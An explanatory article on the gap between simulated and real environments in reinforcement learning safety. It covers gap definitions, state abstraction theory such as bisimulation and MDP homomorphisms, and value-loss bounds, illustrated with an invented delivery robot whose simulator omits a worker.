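# The gap between simulated training environments and the real world in reinforcement learning safety

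## Simulators, real environments and what is compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Trial and error on a real robot, a power grid or a public road is slow and expensive, and some of the errors hurt people. Engineers therefore often train the program in a simulator, an artificial environment in software, before letting it act in the real one. The program usually performs worse there than in the simulator, and roboticists call this drop in performance the "reality gap" or "sim-to-real gap".

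Lost performance is only part of the safety problem. Designers write the score with the simulator's states in mind, but the real world has more states and different rules for moving between them. A learner can therefore score well while causing harm that the score doesn't measure. No single theory covers the whole problem. The relevant results come from sim-to-real research in robotics, reinforcement learning theory, and agent foundations, a field that studies idealised models of goal-directed systems.

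### What simulators are for

Some simulators carry more risk than others. Jiang (2025), in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, distinguishes a "digital twin" from a "vibe simulator". A digital twin closely replicates the real system, and engineers deploy the behaviour learned from its data. A vibe simulator is much cruder. Engineers use it to test their whole procedure, from data collection through learning to the final evaluation, then discard the simulated behaviour and train on real data. Jiang arrived at the distinction during a project on wireless networks. Jiang had suggested building a simulator first, meaning a vibe simulator, but a collaborator had a digital twin in mind and objected that modelling how the beams reflect would be a huge research project in itself.

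An error in a vibe simulator mostly wastes engineering time, but an error in a digital twin carries over to the deployed robot. Jiang adds that accurate twins are hard to build where human psychology or biology plays a part. This is a problem for safety, because the people near a machine are what a designer would most like the simulator to get right. Learning directly in the real system is also difficult, because actions there have real consequences, so safety and cost limit how freely the learner can explore.

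### The decision process and the delivery robot

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a), a number for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The process may stop after a fixed number of steps, as in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021), or a discount factor between 0 and 1 may shrink the rewards of later steps, as in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025).

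A policy π is the learner's rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards in one run. Two runs of the same policy can have different returns by chance, so the policy's value V(π) is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. Training searches for a policy with a high value.

A utility function U assigns a number to each state, and the reward for a step is then the utility of the state it leads to. The visitation distribution d_π(s) records how often each state occurs when the learner follows π. With these two the value has a short form:

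V(π) = Σ_s d_π(s) · U(s)

For a single decision, d_π(s) is the probability of ending in s. Over longer runs, it is the expected number of visits to s, with later visits discounted if there is a discount factor. The formula separates the visitation distribution, which depends on the environment and the policy, from the utility function, which depends on what the designers thought of. Either can go wrong without the other.

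In an invented example, a delivery robot starts at a depot and commits to a long or a short route. Its simulator has three end states: long, with utility 8; short, with utility 10; and detour, with utility 4. These three numbers make up the simulated utility, U_S. Each route always leads to the end state of the same name, so the robot never reaches detour in the simulator. Training produces a policy that always takes the short route, because short has a higher utility than long.

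The real streets differ from the simulated ones. On the real streets, something blocks the short route with probability 0.25 and forces the robot onto the detour. When the route is open, a worker is present with probability 0.2, whereas the simulator has no worker. The full utility, U, is what the designers would assign to real states if they could list them all. For a trip past the worker, U is −40 instead of 10.

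| Real outcome | When it occurs | Simulated utility | Full utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | The robot chooses long | 8 | 8 |
| Detour | It chooses short and the route is blocked (probability 0.25) | 4 | 4 |
| Short route, no worker | It chooses short, the route is open and nobody is there (0.8 of open trips) | 10 | 10 |
| Short route, worker present | It chooses short, the route is open and a worker is there (0.2 of open trips) | 10 | −40 |

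The column of simulated utilities relies on a state map, φ, which assigns to each real state the simulated state that represents it. Here φ maps the short route to the same simulated state whether or not a worker is present. What a good map must preserve is a separate question.

The designers checked the simulator and the utility function under a reference policy that takes the short route 10% of the time. In the simulator, its visitation distribution is therefore 0.9 on long and 0.1 on short, while the trained policy's is 1 on short.

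### Two subtractions under one name

Papers on sim-to-real transfer use the word "gap" for two different quantities. Da and colleagues compare one policy with itself in the two environments:

G(π) = ψ_S(π) − ψ_R(π)

Here ψ is any measure of performance, which the evaluator must calibrate and apply identically in the simulator (S) and in reality (R). Call this the same-policy gap. Chen and colleagues stay in the real environment and compare the transferred policy with the best one available there:

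Gap(π) = V_R(π_best) − V_R(π)

This is the best-policy gap. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) repeats the definition. Its verbal explanation mentions the simulation phase, which could mislead a quick reader because both values in the formula are for the real environment.

Either gap can be zero while the other is large. Suppose a policy earns 10 in the simulator and 6 in reality, and no policy could earn more than 6 in reality. The same-policy gap is 4 because the simulated score was too high, but the best-policy gap is 0 because there was no better policy to deploy. If a policy instead earns 5 in both environments while another could have earned 9 in reality, the same-policy gap is 0 and the best-policy gap is 4. The same-policy gap can also be negative, when a policy earns more in reality than in the simulator. An engineer can estimate the same-policy gap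 by running one policy in both environments, whereas the best-policy gap requires the value of a policy that nobody has found, and it appears mostly in theorems.

There is a reason to expect simulated scores to err on the high side. Training looks for whatever scores well, and an error in the simulator's physics that raises the score is as good as a real improvement. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the result the simulation optimisation bias and warn that a policy which exploits such errors can damage the robot. They treat the simulator's physical parameters, such as masses and friction, as random. Let J(θ) be the value of the policy with parameters θ, averaged over all settings of the physics, and let Ĵ_n(θ) be its average over n sampled settings. Then

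E[max_θ Ĵ_n(θ)] − max_θ J(θ) ≥ 0

On any sample, the top-scoring policy scores at least as high as the truly best policy, whose score is correct on average. The top score is therefore, on average, either too high or exact. Muratore and colleagues also show that the expected bias does not grow as n increases. But this reasoning covers only sampling error within one family of simulators, and it assumes the real system is another draw from that family. Sampling more friction values does not correct for something missing from every simulator, such as a worker on the short route.

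Neither subtraction specifies which utility function to use, and for safety this matters more than the choice between the two subtractions. If an evaluator follows the rule of identical measurement and uses the simulated utility on both sides, a trip past the worker counts as 10 in reality too, and the same-policy gap misses the harm. If the evaluator uses the simulated utility in the simulator and the full utility in reality, the gap includes the harm but combines the effect of changing the environment with the effect of changing the utility function. The best-policy gap avoids this problem because both of its terms are values in the real environment, but it requires the full utility, which the designers could not write down.

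### Observation, action, transition and reward

Da and colleagues sort the causes of the gap by the parts of the decision process. An observation gap arises when a real sensor delivers less information than the simulated one, or delivers it in another form. For example, simulators often give the learner the complete state, while a camera has noise and blind spots. Action gaps arise because the simulator reduces movements to a few discrete options, or because of delays between command and motion. In a transition gap, the same action in the same state leads to each next state with different probabilities in simulation and in reality. They give two sources for the reward gap. Delayed or coarse actions change the outcome and therefore the reward, and designers tend to base the reward function on the simulator they have, so it misses cases that occur only in reality. The delivery robot has a transition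 gap (the blocked route) and a reward gap caused by missing cases.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to agents that run on large language models and similar general-purpose systems. Such an agent acts by calling tools, which means sending a program the name of a function and values for its parameters. Here the simulator is a clean benchmark, and the real world is the requests of actual users. A typing error in a request is an observation gap, two tools with the same name are an action gap, a server timeout is a transition gap, and a hidden usage fee is a reward gap.

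Their worked example comes from Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), who in *Lost in Execution* translated the requests of an English benchmark into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo but left the tools unchanged. A user might ask in Chinese for the weather in New York. The model understands the request and picks the right function, but it fills in the city's name in Chinese, and the tool accepts only English. Liu and colleagues report that the error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese for GPT-5, and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. When Luo and colleagues kept the parameter values in English and translated only the words around them, several models did about as well as on fully English requests, which is good evidence that comprehension was not the obstacle. In Igbo, however, the models more often misunderstood the request itself. Automatically translating the request or the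 values reduced the errors, but not to the English level. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, got substantial improvement from further training on correct examples, so this gap looks more like a lack of relevant training data than a fixed limit of the models.

Liu and colleagues classify the case as an observation gap because the language of the request changed, but it could equally be classified as an action gap because the faulty value is part of the call the model sends. This ambiguity also affects how the gaps are measured. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 tool-calling tasks disturbed in 22 ways. Observation disturbances lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, transition disturbances by about 30 and reward disturbances by about 40. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested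 seven models and found that disturbances of tool output and observation did the most damage. These results need not conflict, because the two benchmarks use different categories. In *AgentRobustBench*, "observation" covers typing errors and rewording, while "reward" covers misleading names and notes about a tool's cost or speed, which the model reads as text and which another author might well call observations. Any ranking of the four gaps therefore depends largely on how they are defined. The *AgentRobustBench* percentages also come from OpenAI's o4-mini and fairly small models of up to 32 billion parameters, none of them near the frontier of late 2026.

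The gaps are also not independent. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on tasks with disturbed observations, actions and reward information, but no transition failures. The training still reduced the model's loss of accuracy under transition failures from 31.5 to 23.1 points, apparently because the model became more likely to retry after an error.

The scheme is a useful checklist, but its use across several papers is weaker evidence for it than it may seem, because Hua Wei of Arizona State University co-wrote the survey by Da and colleagues, the paper by Liu and colleagues, the translation study and *AgentRobustBench*. For safety, the word "reward" needs particular care because it can cover two different problems. A model that ignores a tool's advertised price chooses poorly by a standard it was given. The robot's utility function leaves out the worker, so even a perfect optimiser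 of that function would drive past him.

### Why an average is not enough

A policy's value is an average, so good outcomes can offset bad ones. A policy that earns 5 on every trip has a value of 5, while one that earns 10 on 99 trips out of 100 and −400 on the other has a value of 5.9, so training will select the second. That may be right if the −400 stands for a broken parcel, but if it stands for an injured person, most designers would want a limit on the probability of injury, however well the other trips went. A safety assessment therefore has to report the probability and size of the worst outcomes as well as the mean. This concern is practical, as Da and colleagues list fatal crashes of self-driving cars among the consequences of failed transfer.

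Engineers have long known of the tension between optimising for the worst case and optimising for the average. Muratore and colleagues contrast robust control, which prepares for the worst case within set bounds, with domain randomisation, which trains across a range of simulated conditions and maximises average performance. Liu and colleagues recommend optimising jointly for performance on clean tasks and under stress. But a worst-case analysis covers only the states that the model contains. In the robot's simulator, the lowest utility is 4, for the detour, so a designer who planned only for the worst simulated outcome would miss the −40, which is absent from the simulator.

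Testing has the same limit. A harm that occurs once in a thousand trips will probably not appear in a hundred trial runs, and running many more on real streets puts people at risk. Da and colleagues describe two substitutes, which are trials on a scaled-down physical test bed and trials in a second simulator, often a more realistic one. The second simulator can expose errors in the first one's physics if its own physics is better, but it can't expose an effect that both simulators lack. If the second simulator also had no worker in it, the delivery robot could take the short route there a million times and the trials would never show a bad trip past a worker.

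## What a state map must preserve

The delivery robot's state map φ sends a trip past the worker and a trip along an empty street to the same simulated state. Every simulator merges some real states, because one with a separate state for every detail of the street would be too hard to build. Whether merging is harmful depends on which differences the map discards, and reinforcement learning theory gives exact conditions for when discarding them is harmless.

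### From real states to simulated ones

Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, study robots whose simulators leave out much of the real state. They assume a known map from each real state to a simulated one. The map may sort real states into a finite number of simulated states, or drop some variables, for example keeping a robot's position and velocity but not its joint angles. They consider the assumption mild, since many robots already run software that turns sensor readings into high-level variables of this kind.

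The map runs from real to simulated because of what the robot has to do once it is deployed. It finds itself in a real state s, but its policy π_S covers only simulated states. So it computes φ(s) and acts as π_S prescribes there:

π(a | s) = π_S(a | φ(s))

Theorists call π the lifted policy. The utility function carries over in the same way. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that adopts a better model of the world after its designers wrote a utility function for the old one. De Blanc proposes mapping each new state to the old model and using the utility found there, which for the robot is U_S(φ(s)).

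A map from simulated states to real ones does neither job. The simulated state "short" stands for two real situations, and the map could return only one of them. If it returned the empty street, a robot that met the worker would have no simulated state in which to look up its action. The map could instead return probabilities, 0.8 for the empty street and 0.2 for the worker, but these describe how often people work on that street, which would change with the hour and the season.

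In de Blanc's own example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells, then discovers that there are five. De Blanc searched numerically for a pair of probabilistic maps between the two models, one in each direction. The map from five cells to four keeps the ends in place and splits the middle cell about evenly between the two inner cells of the old model. De Blanc describes the round trip, from five cells to four and back, as close to leaving everything unchanged. That overstates the match, since the middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. The right-hand end, which is the agent's goal, survives the round trip, so the lost detail does no harm to this particular goal.

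### Two conditions for an exact map

Write P_R for the real transition probabilities and P_S for the simulated ones. A map is exact if it meets a utility condition and a transition condition. The utility condition is

U(s) = U_S(φ(s)) for every real state s.

The transition condition is

Σ_{s′: φ(s′) = z} P_R(s′ | s, a) = P_S(z | φ(s), a) for every real state s, action a and simulated state z.

The sum on the left is the total probability of reaching a real state that the map sends to z. Merged states must therefore have the same utility and, under each action, the same probability of moving to each simulated state. They can lead to different real states. For example, two merged streets may end at different doors, as long as the map merges the doors too.

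Ravindran and Barto's *Approximate Homomorphisms* calls a map of this kind an MDP homomorphism (a structure-preserving map between Markov decision processes). The paper's definition also allows the map to relabel actions differently in different states. For example, in a square grid that is symmetric about its diagonal, moving east from one cell can be equivalent to moving north from its mirror image, and the map may merge the two cells if it also swaps the directions. The paper attaches rewards to a state and an action, not to the state reached, but the two conditions above imply the paper's conditions, because if the probabilities and utilities of the simulated states agree, so does the expected utility of the next step.

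Bisimulation is the same idea applied within a single process. It comes from concurrency theory, the study of programs that run side by side. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) sets out the version for decision processes. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Although this definition refers to itself, an algorithm can find the groups by starting with all states in one group, splitting any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching the current groups, and repeating until nothing splits. The number of operations grows with the number of actions times the cube of the number of states.

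Bisimulation determines which real states a designer may safely merge, while a homomorphism also requires the simulator to have the right numbers for the merged groups. An engineer needs to know which requirement has failed. If the merged states behave alike but the simulator has a wrong probability, the engineer can correct the probability and keep the map. If the merged states behave differently, no choice of numbers will make the simulator right for all of them.

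The robot example fails both the dynamics condition and the utility condition. If the robot chooses short at the depot, the simulator gives probability 1 to the state "short" and 0 to "detour", while the real probabilities, after applying the map, are 0.75 and 0.25. The usual measure of this difference, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25. Changing one number in the simulator would remove this dynamics error. The utility condition fails because the map merges two states with full utilities of 10 and −40, and no single value for "short" can match both. The best compromise, −15, is wrong by 25 points for each state.

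### Why the optimal policy carries over

If a map is exact, the best policy in the simulator becomes a best policy in reality when lifted. The proof works backwards from the last step. Let V_k(s) be the highest expected return from the real state s with k steps left, and let W_k(z) be the same quantity for the simulated state z. With no steps left, both are zero. Now suppose that V_k(s) = W_k(φ(s)) for every real state, and consider an action a with one more step to go. Its expected return in reality is

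Σ_{s′} P_R(s′ | s, a) · [U(s′) + γ V_k(s′)]

= Σ_{s′} P_R(s′ | s, a) · [U_S(φ(s′)) + γ W_k(φ(s′))]

= Σ_z P_S(z | φ(s), a) · [U_S(z) + γ W_k(z)]

where γ is the discount factor. The second line uses the utility condition and the supposition about k steps. The third groups the real states by the simulated state that stands for them, then applies the transition condition. The result is the action's expected return in the simulator. Every action therefore has the same value in s as in φ(s), and an action that is best in one is best in the other. The argument then repeats for longer runs, and with γ below 1 it extends to runs without end, because the contribution of very late steps shrinks towards zero.

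*A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the result in a more general setting and shows that an exact map preserves the value of the optimal policy and of every lifted policy. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) credits the theorem about optimal policies to Ravindran and Barto (2001).

A real policy could also act differently in two states that the map merges, which no simulator policy can do. The proof covers this case because it compares all the actions in each real state separately. Under an exact map, a policy that uses the discarded details can do no better than one that ignores them. This guarantee requires the utility condition to hold for the full utility, so a map is not exact if the simulator omits an effect that changes the utility.

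### How much merged states need to share

The two conditions are sufficient for an optimal policy to carry over, but stricter than necessary. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman classified the alternatives as types of state abstraction, which means replacing detailed states with coarser ones. Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarises the five types, ordered from strictest to loosest.

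| Type | What merged states share | Is the best policy of the abstract model optimal in the original? |
|---|---|---|
| φ_model | Rewards and probabilities of reaching each group (as in bisimulation) | Yes |
| φ_Qπ | The value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| φ_Q* | The value of each action when the learner acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| φ_a* | The best action and its value | Yes |
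| φ_π* | The best action only | Not always |

Merging states that need the same action, as in the last row, can mislead the learner earlier, when it decides whether to go to those states. The delivery robot has nothing left to decide once it has arrived, so its end states all share a best action, and a φ_π* map may merge the trip past the worker with the trip along the empty street. But the robot chooses its route at the depot, and that choice depends on what the end states are worth. Since both now share a single utility of 10, it chooses the short route.

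Walsh and colleagues illustrate the looser types with a small grid world whose state consists of the learner's position, a colour setting and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that grows with the current colour setting. The best policy never uses this action, but a φ_Q* map still has to keep the colour because the action's value depends on it. A φ_a* map keeps only the two position coordinates. The φ_π* map keeps only one coordinate, and planning with it produces a worse policy.

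Moving from φ_Q* to φ_a* has a safety drawback that the theorem doesn't show, which is that a φ_a* map no longer preserves how bad the wrong actions are. This makes no difference to a learner that always acts optimally, but a real robot sometimes explores, misreads a sensor or has a faulty motor, and its designers then need to know whether a mistake would waste a minute or injure someone.

### Approximate maps and distances between states

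Exact maps are rare. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out that exact maps are no help in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. Most streets are like this. Sometimes part of a task has an exact map when the whole does not. *SMDP Homomorphisms* (Ravindran and Barto) describes a building in which a learner must collect an object from each of five rooms. The complete task has no smaller exact model, but the five subtasks of fetching an object and leaving the room can share one.

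The exact conditions are also sensitive to small changes. In an example from Ferns and colleagues with four states and one action, all four states are bisimilar if none gives a reward. If one state gives even a tiny reward, two others that reach it with slightly different probabilities are no longer bisimilar, though their values are almost equal. Since engineers estimate probabilities from data, hardly any two states would meet the conditions.

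Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance, the bisimulation metric. In the form that *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses, the distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = max_a [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. W_d is the Kantorovich or Wasserstein distance, which measures how different two sets of transition probabilities are. Picture each as a heap of sand spread over the states. W_d is the lowest cost of reshaping one heap into the other, if moving an amount p from state x to state y costs p times d(x, y). The definition uses d on both sides, so a computer starts with zero for every pair and applies the formula repeatedly. Each round shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ, so the numbers settle on a unique answer.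 Bisimilar states have distance zero, and for any two states

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

where V* is the value when the learner acts optimally.

Unlike total variation, the metric depends on where misplaced probability goes. The blocked street moves a probability of 0.25 from "short" to "detour", and the total variation distance would be 0.25 whether the robot ended up on a slightly longer street or in a river. The simulated utilities of "short" and "detour" differ by 6 points, so the move contributes 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 to the metric's distance. The blockage lowers the real value of the short route, measured by the same utility, by exactly this amount, from 10 to 8.5.

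Ferns and colleagues compared the two measures on a grid of 25 cells, merging cells whose distance fell below a threshold. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total variation measure jumped from merging almost nothing to merging everything as the threshold rose, so it is a poor guide to partial merging. But it was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. The theoretical error bounds had much the same shape as the actual errors, but became looser as the discount factor rose.

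Later work removed some restrictions. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008) allowed for relabelled actions, so that states at distance zero are exactly those that a homomorphism may merge. They also obtained a tighter bound on the difference in value. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) measures distances between states of two different processes, which is necessary for comparing a simulator with reality. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends the value bounds to some problems without discounting, including those whose total return is finite, such as the robot's single trip.

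### The value-loss bound

A distance between states doesn't yet show how much a designer loses by training on the merged model. Ravindran and Barto derive a bound from earlier work by the operations researcher Ward Whitt. It limits the loss, which is the largest difference, over all real starting states, between the optimal value and the value of the lifted policy:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · [ K_r + γ/(1 − γ) · δ · K_p/2 ]

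K_r is the reward error, the largest difference between a real reward and the simulated reward that stands for it. K_p/2 is the transition error, the largest total variation distance between real and simulated probabilities after applying the map. δ is the highest simulated reward minus the lowest. The harm from misplaced probability is proportional to how much worse the wrong state can be, and two simulated states can differ in value by at most δ/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) in front of the bracket accounts for small errors that can recur at every step. The factor of 2 is needed because the simulated value can be too high for the chosen action and too low for the best one.

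The robot decides only once and has no discount factor, so the formula doesn't apply directly, but the same reasoning gives a simpler version (the figures here are calculations for the invented example, not published results). The simulated value of a route can be wrong by at most the largest utility error plus δ times the transition error. That is 50 + 6 × 0.25 = 51.5 points, and doubling it gives a bound of 103 on the loss. The actual loss is much smaller. Under the full utility, the short route is worth

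0.25 × 4 + 0.60 × 10 + 0.15 × (−40) = 1

and the long route is worth 8, so the robot loses 7 points by choosing short. The bound is loose mainly because it counts the 50-point error as though it occurred on every trip, when the robot passes the worker on 15% of its trips along the short route. In exchange, the bound holds whichever policy the robot follows, so it doesn't depend on how often anyone expected the robot to go that way.

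The bound quickly becomes uninformative as runs get longer. If the rewards are exactly right and only the transitions are wrong, a transition error of 0.056 is enough for the bound to exceed the whole range of possible values when the discount factor is 0.9. When the discount factor is 0.99, an error of about 0.005 is enough. A robot that makes hundreds of small movements would therefore need a very accurate simulator before the formula guaranteed anything. Ravindran and Barto add that the error can be unbounded without discounting.

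The actual loss can also be zero when the errors are large, because a policy depends only on which action ranks highest. The robot's transition error alone does no harm, since with the simulated utility and the real streets, the short route is worth 8.5 and the long one 8. The ranking would change only if the street were blocked more than a third of the time. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls this requirement "optimal policy equivalence", meaning that optimal policies in one model correspond to optimal policies in the other.

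Ravindran and Barto also observe that their approximate definition allows a map from any decision process to any other. In an approximate homomorphism, the reduced model's numbers are weighted averages over the merged states, and those states may differ by any amount. Since an approximate map always exists, only the sizes of K_r and K_p are evidence that a simulator is adequate.

Whether a coarse map supports a good decision also depends on how the merged states are weighted. If the designers had known the full utilities of the two merged trips and averaged them by frequency, "short" would have had a utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0, and the learner would have chosen the long route. But Ravindran and Barto note that during learning the weights depend on how often the learner visits each merged state, so they can change when its policy changes.

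### A map is good only for a given utility function

Both conditions depend on the utility function. The transition condition does so indirectly, because the utilities determine which states a designer can merge. Suppose the delivery company cared only whether the parcel arrived and assigned 1 to every completed trip. A map could then merge the long route, the short route and the detour into a single state called "delivered" and still be exact. The same map would be useless for the simulated utility, because it would not distinguish trips worth 8 from trips worth 10. The robot's actual map satisfies the utility condition perfectly if real trips are scored by the simulated utility, but misses by 50 points if they are scored by the full one.

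No map that merges states is safe for every utility function. If a map merges two states, it fails for a utility function that assigns 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. The most designers can do is keep apart states that a plausible utility function would value differently, and each distinction they keep makes the simulator larger.

Ravindran and Barto's *SMDP Homomorphisms* describes an automatic way to find the variables that an exact map must keep. The procedure starts with every variable that affects the reward, then adds every variable that affects those, and so on. Suppose an engineer built a detailed simulator that included the worker, then simplified it with this procedure using the simulated utility. The procedure would remove the worker, because he affects neither the reward nor the robot's movement, and the resulting map would still count as exact.

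Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, say that bisimulation metrics have the advantage of ignoring features irrelevant to the reward. This is an advantage for the moving background objects in their experiments, but the metric can't distinguish a feature that doesn't matter from one that the designers forgot to score. The distance between the trip past the worker and the trip along the empty street is 0 under the simulated utility and 50 under the full utility. A small bisimulation distance is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that the utility function used to compute it is complete.

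Composing the simulated utility function with the state map, as de Blanc proposes, can't supply the missing utility of −40 either. U_S(φ(s)) is always one of the simulated utilities, which are 4, 8 and 10. If the map returns probabilities, the result is a weighted average of these, which can't be below 4.

### When one state is not enough

So far the map has taken a single real state as its input. Sometimes no such map can support a correct simulator, because what happens next depends on details that the map discards but that past events would reveal. Deng and colleagues give the example of NAO, a small humanoid robot. Its real state has 30 dimensions, including the positions of its joints, while a simple simulator might record only its position and velocity on the floor. A robot standing firmly and one that is unsteady after a sharp turn can have the same position and velocity but need different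 actions. The usual remedy for a dynamics error is to correct the simulator's probabilities until they match real data. Here that would average the behavior of steady and unsteady robots, which is wrong for both. The simulated states lack the Markov property, because the past helps to predict the next state even when the current one is known.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that roadworks in the delivery example last for several trips. If the short route was blocked on the previous trip, it is blocked again with probability 0.7, and if it was open, it is blocked with probability 0.1. In the long run it is still blocked on 25% of trips, so a simulator that uses a probability of 0.25 would match the average but have the wrong probability for every trip. By the simulated utility, the short route is worth 5.8 on average after a blocked trip and 9.4 after an open one, so the robot should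 take the long route after a blockage. If the robot can always learn from a traffic report whether the short route was blocked on the previous trip, this policy has an average utility of 9.05, against 8.5 for always choosing the short route.

The designers could split the simulated depot into two states, one for each kind of previous trip. But the real depot looks the same after either kind, so the map must use the robot's history as well as its present surroundings to determine which state applies. Deng and colleagues reach the same conclusion for walking robots, and make both the simulator's corrections and the policy depend on the sequence of past simulated states and actions.

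*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) defines homomorphisms on histories instead of single states. If the simplified process has the Markov property, its optimal policy is also optimal in the original process when applied to histories through the map. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also covers simplified processes without that property. If every action has the same optimal value in all the histories merged into one simplified state, a policy that makes one fixed choice in each such state can still be nearly optimal. This isn't guaranteed if only the value of the best action is the same, because the histories can require different actions.

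Histories help only if the past has left some trace in the robot's records. Mahajan and Zhang assume that each observation can come from only one underlying state. They warn that without this assumption their guarantees about values can fail, because one observation may then fit states with very different values. They consider the assumption reasonable for rich observations, such as camera images of an object from several angles. It is less secure on a street, where a worker may have been standing behind a parked van since before the robot arrived. The robot's images would then be the same as if the pavement were empty, and no map computed from those images could distinguish the two cases.

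## How state maps are constructed and tested

Knowing the conditions for an exact map isn't enough to build one. In practice, engineers first choose which features the simulator will have. They then use data from the real system to correct the simulator's dynamics or to teach the robot which simulated state it is in. The methods differ in the data they need and the assumption they rely on, and hardly any check the utility function.

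### Features chosen by hand

In the simplest method, a designer lists the variables that seem relevant, such as the delivery robot's street and whether it has arrived, and ignores the rest. The designer relies only on knowledge of the task and has no formal objective. The method works if the ignored variables affect neither the utility nor the probabilities of the next simulated state.

One argument for choosing by hand is that, as de Blanc notes, a programmer who assigns utilities directly to states has to understand those states, and the states in a model that an agent learned from experience may not be comprehensible.

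Deng and colleagues varied the features in an experiment with a walking humanoid. They trained policies in three simplified simulators and tested them in a full simulation of the robot, which stood in for reality. The crudest simulator treated the upper body as one rigid piece and recorded only leg positions, joint angles and foot contacts. When they transferred policies from it without any correction, the runs ended within 63 time steps. A second simulator restored the positions and velocities of all the joints, and every training method became more stable. Adding the centre of mass and the body's velocity brought smaller gains. They conclude that keeping the essential information is the most effective way to improve transfer. But they judged the features by how well the robot kept walking, and such a test can't reveal a missing variable that matters to bystanders but not to the robot's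 balance.

### Fitting the simulator to real trajectories

Once the features are fixed, engineers can adjust the simulator's parameters until its motions match recorded real ones, a process called system identification. For example, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot-arm laboratories, to test policies trained on real data.

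Their inputs are recordings in which a real arm carried out a known sequence of actions. They replay the same actions in the simulator from the same starting pose and compare the two paths of the gripper. The unknowns are the stiffness p and damping d of the controllers that move the joints, and the objective is to minimise

L(p, d) = (1/T) Σ_i ‖x_i − x′_i‖ + (1/T) Σ_i θ_i/2

where x_i and x′_i are the real and simulated positions of the gripper at step i, θ_i is the angle between its two orientations, and T is the number of steps. The search uses simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Li and colleagues ran it three times, each time over a narrower range around the best values so far. The recordings came from public datasets, so they needed no new data.

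The method assumes that some parameter values make the simulated robot move like the real one, though they need not be the real robot's values. When Li and colleagues copied the stiffness and damping from the real controllers, the simulated arm tracked the real one badly and missed the drinks can it was supposed to pick up. It succeeded with the fitted values. The fitted values presumably compensate for other errors in the simulator, and they may not do so for motions unlike the recorded ones.

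For the delivery robot, the parameter to fit is the probability of a blocked street, which an engineer can estimate by counting how often the street is blocked. After 100 real trips along the short route, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points. The long route has the higher simulated utility if the true probability is above one third, so an estimate of 25% would be only about two standard errors below that threshold. The reference policy takes the short route one time in ten, so collecting those 100 trips would take about 1,000 deliveries.

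Other methods correct the actions instead of the parameters. In a grounded action transformation, one learned model predicts the state that the real robot would reach after an action, and another finds the action that would take the simulator to that state. The simulator then carries out this action instead of the original. For example, if a real motor turns only 9 degrees on a command of 10, the simulator receives a command of 9. The method requires that some simulated action can produce the real outcome. In the delivery robot's simulator, neither action ever leads to the detour, so no substitution could reproduce a blocked trip, and the engineer would have to change the transition probabilities.

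### Learning which simulated state the robot is in

System identification requires the engineer to already know which simulated state each real observation belongs to. *Provably sample-efficient RL with side information about latent dynamics* (Liu, Misra and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that works without this knowledge. Its example is a robot that has a camera and the floor plan of a building but doesn't know which view belongs to which place. The floor plan serves as a deterministic simulator, in which each action in each state has exactly one result.

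The TASID algorithm first computes a cautious policy on the floor plan, then learns the map one time step at a time. The robot knows where it starts. To learn about a later step, it follows the policy up to that point, takes a random action, and records the camera images from before and after. It repeats this many times and trains a model to guess the action from the two images.

On a later run, the model infers from each pair of consecutive images the action that most probably connects them. This "shadow action" can differ from the one the robot tried to take, for instance if its wheels slipped. Replaying the shadow actions on the floor plan from the starting point gives the robot's simulated state, and the cautious policy prescribes what to do there, so the map's input is the whole sequence of images. The method doesn't require advance information about what any place looks like, but one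 wrong shadow action can make the simulated state wrong for the rest of the run.

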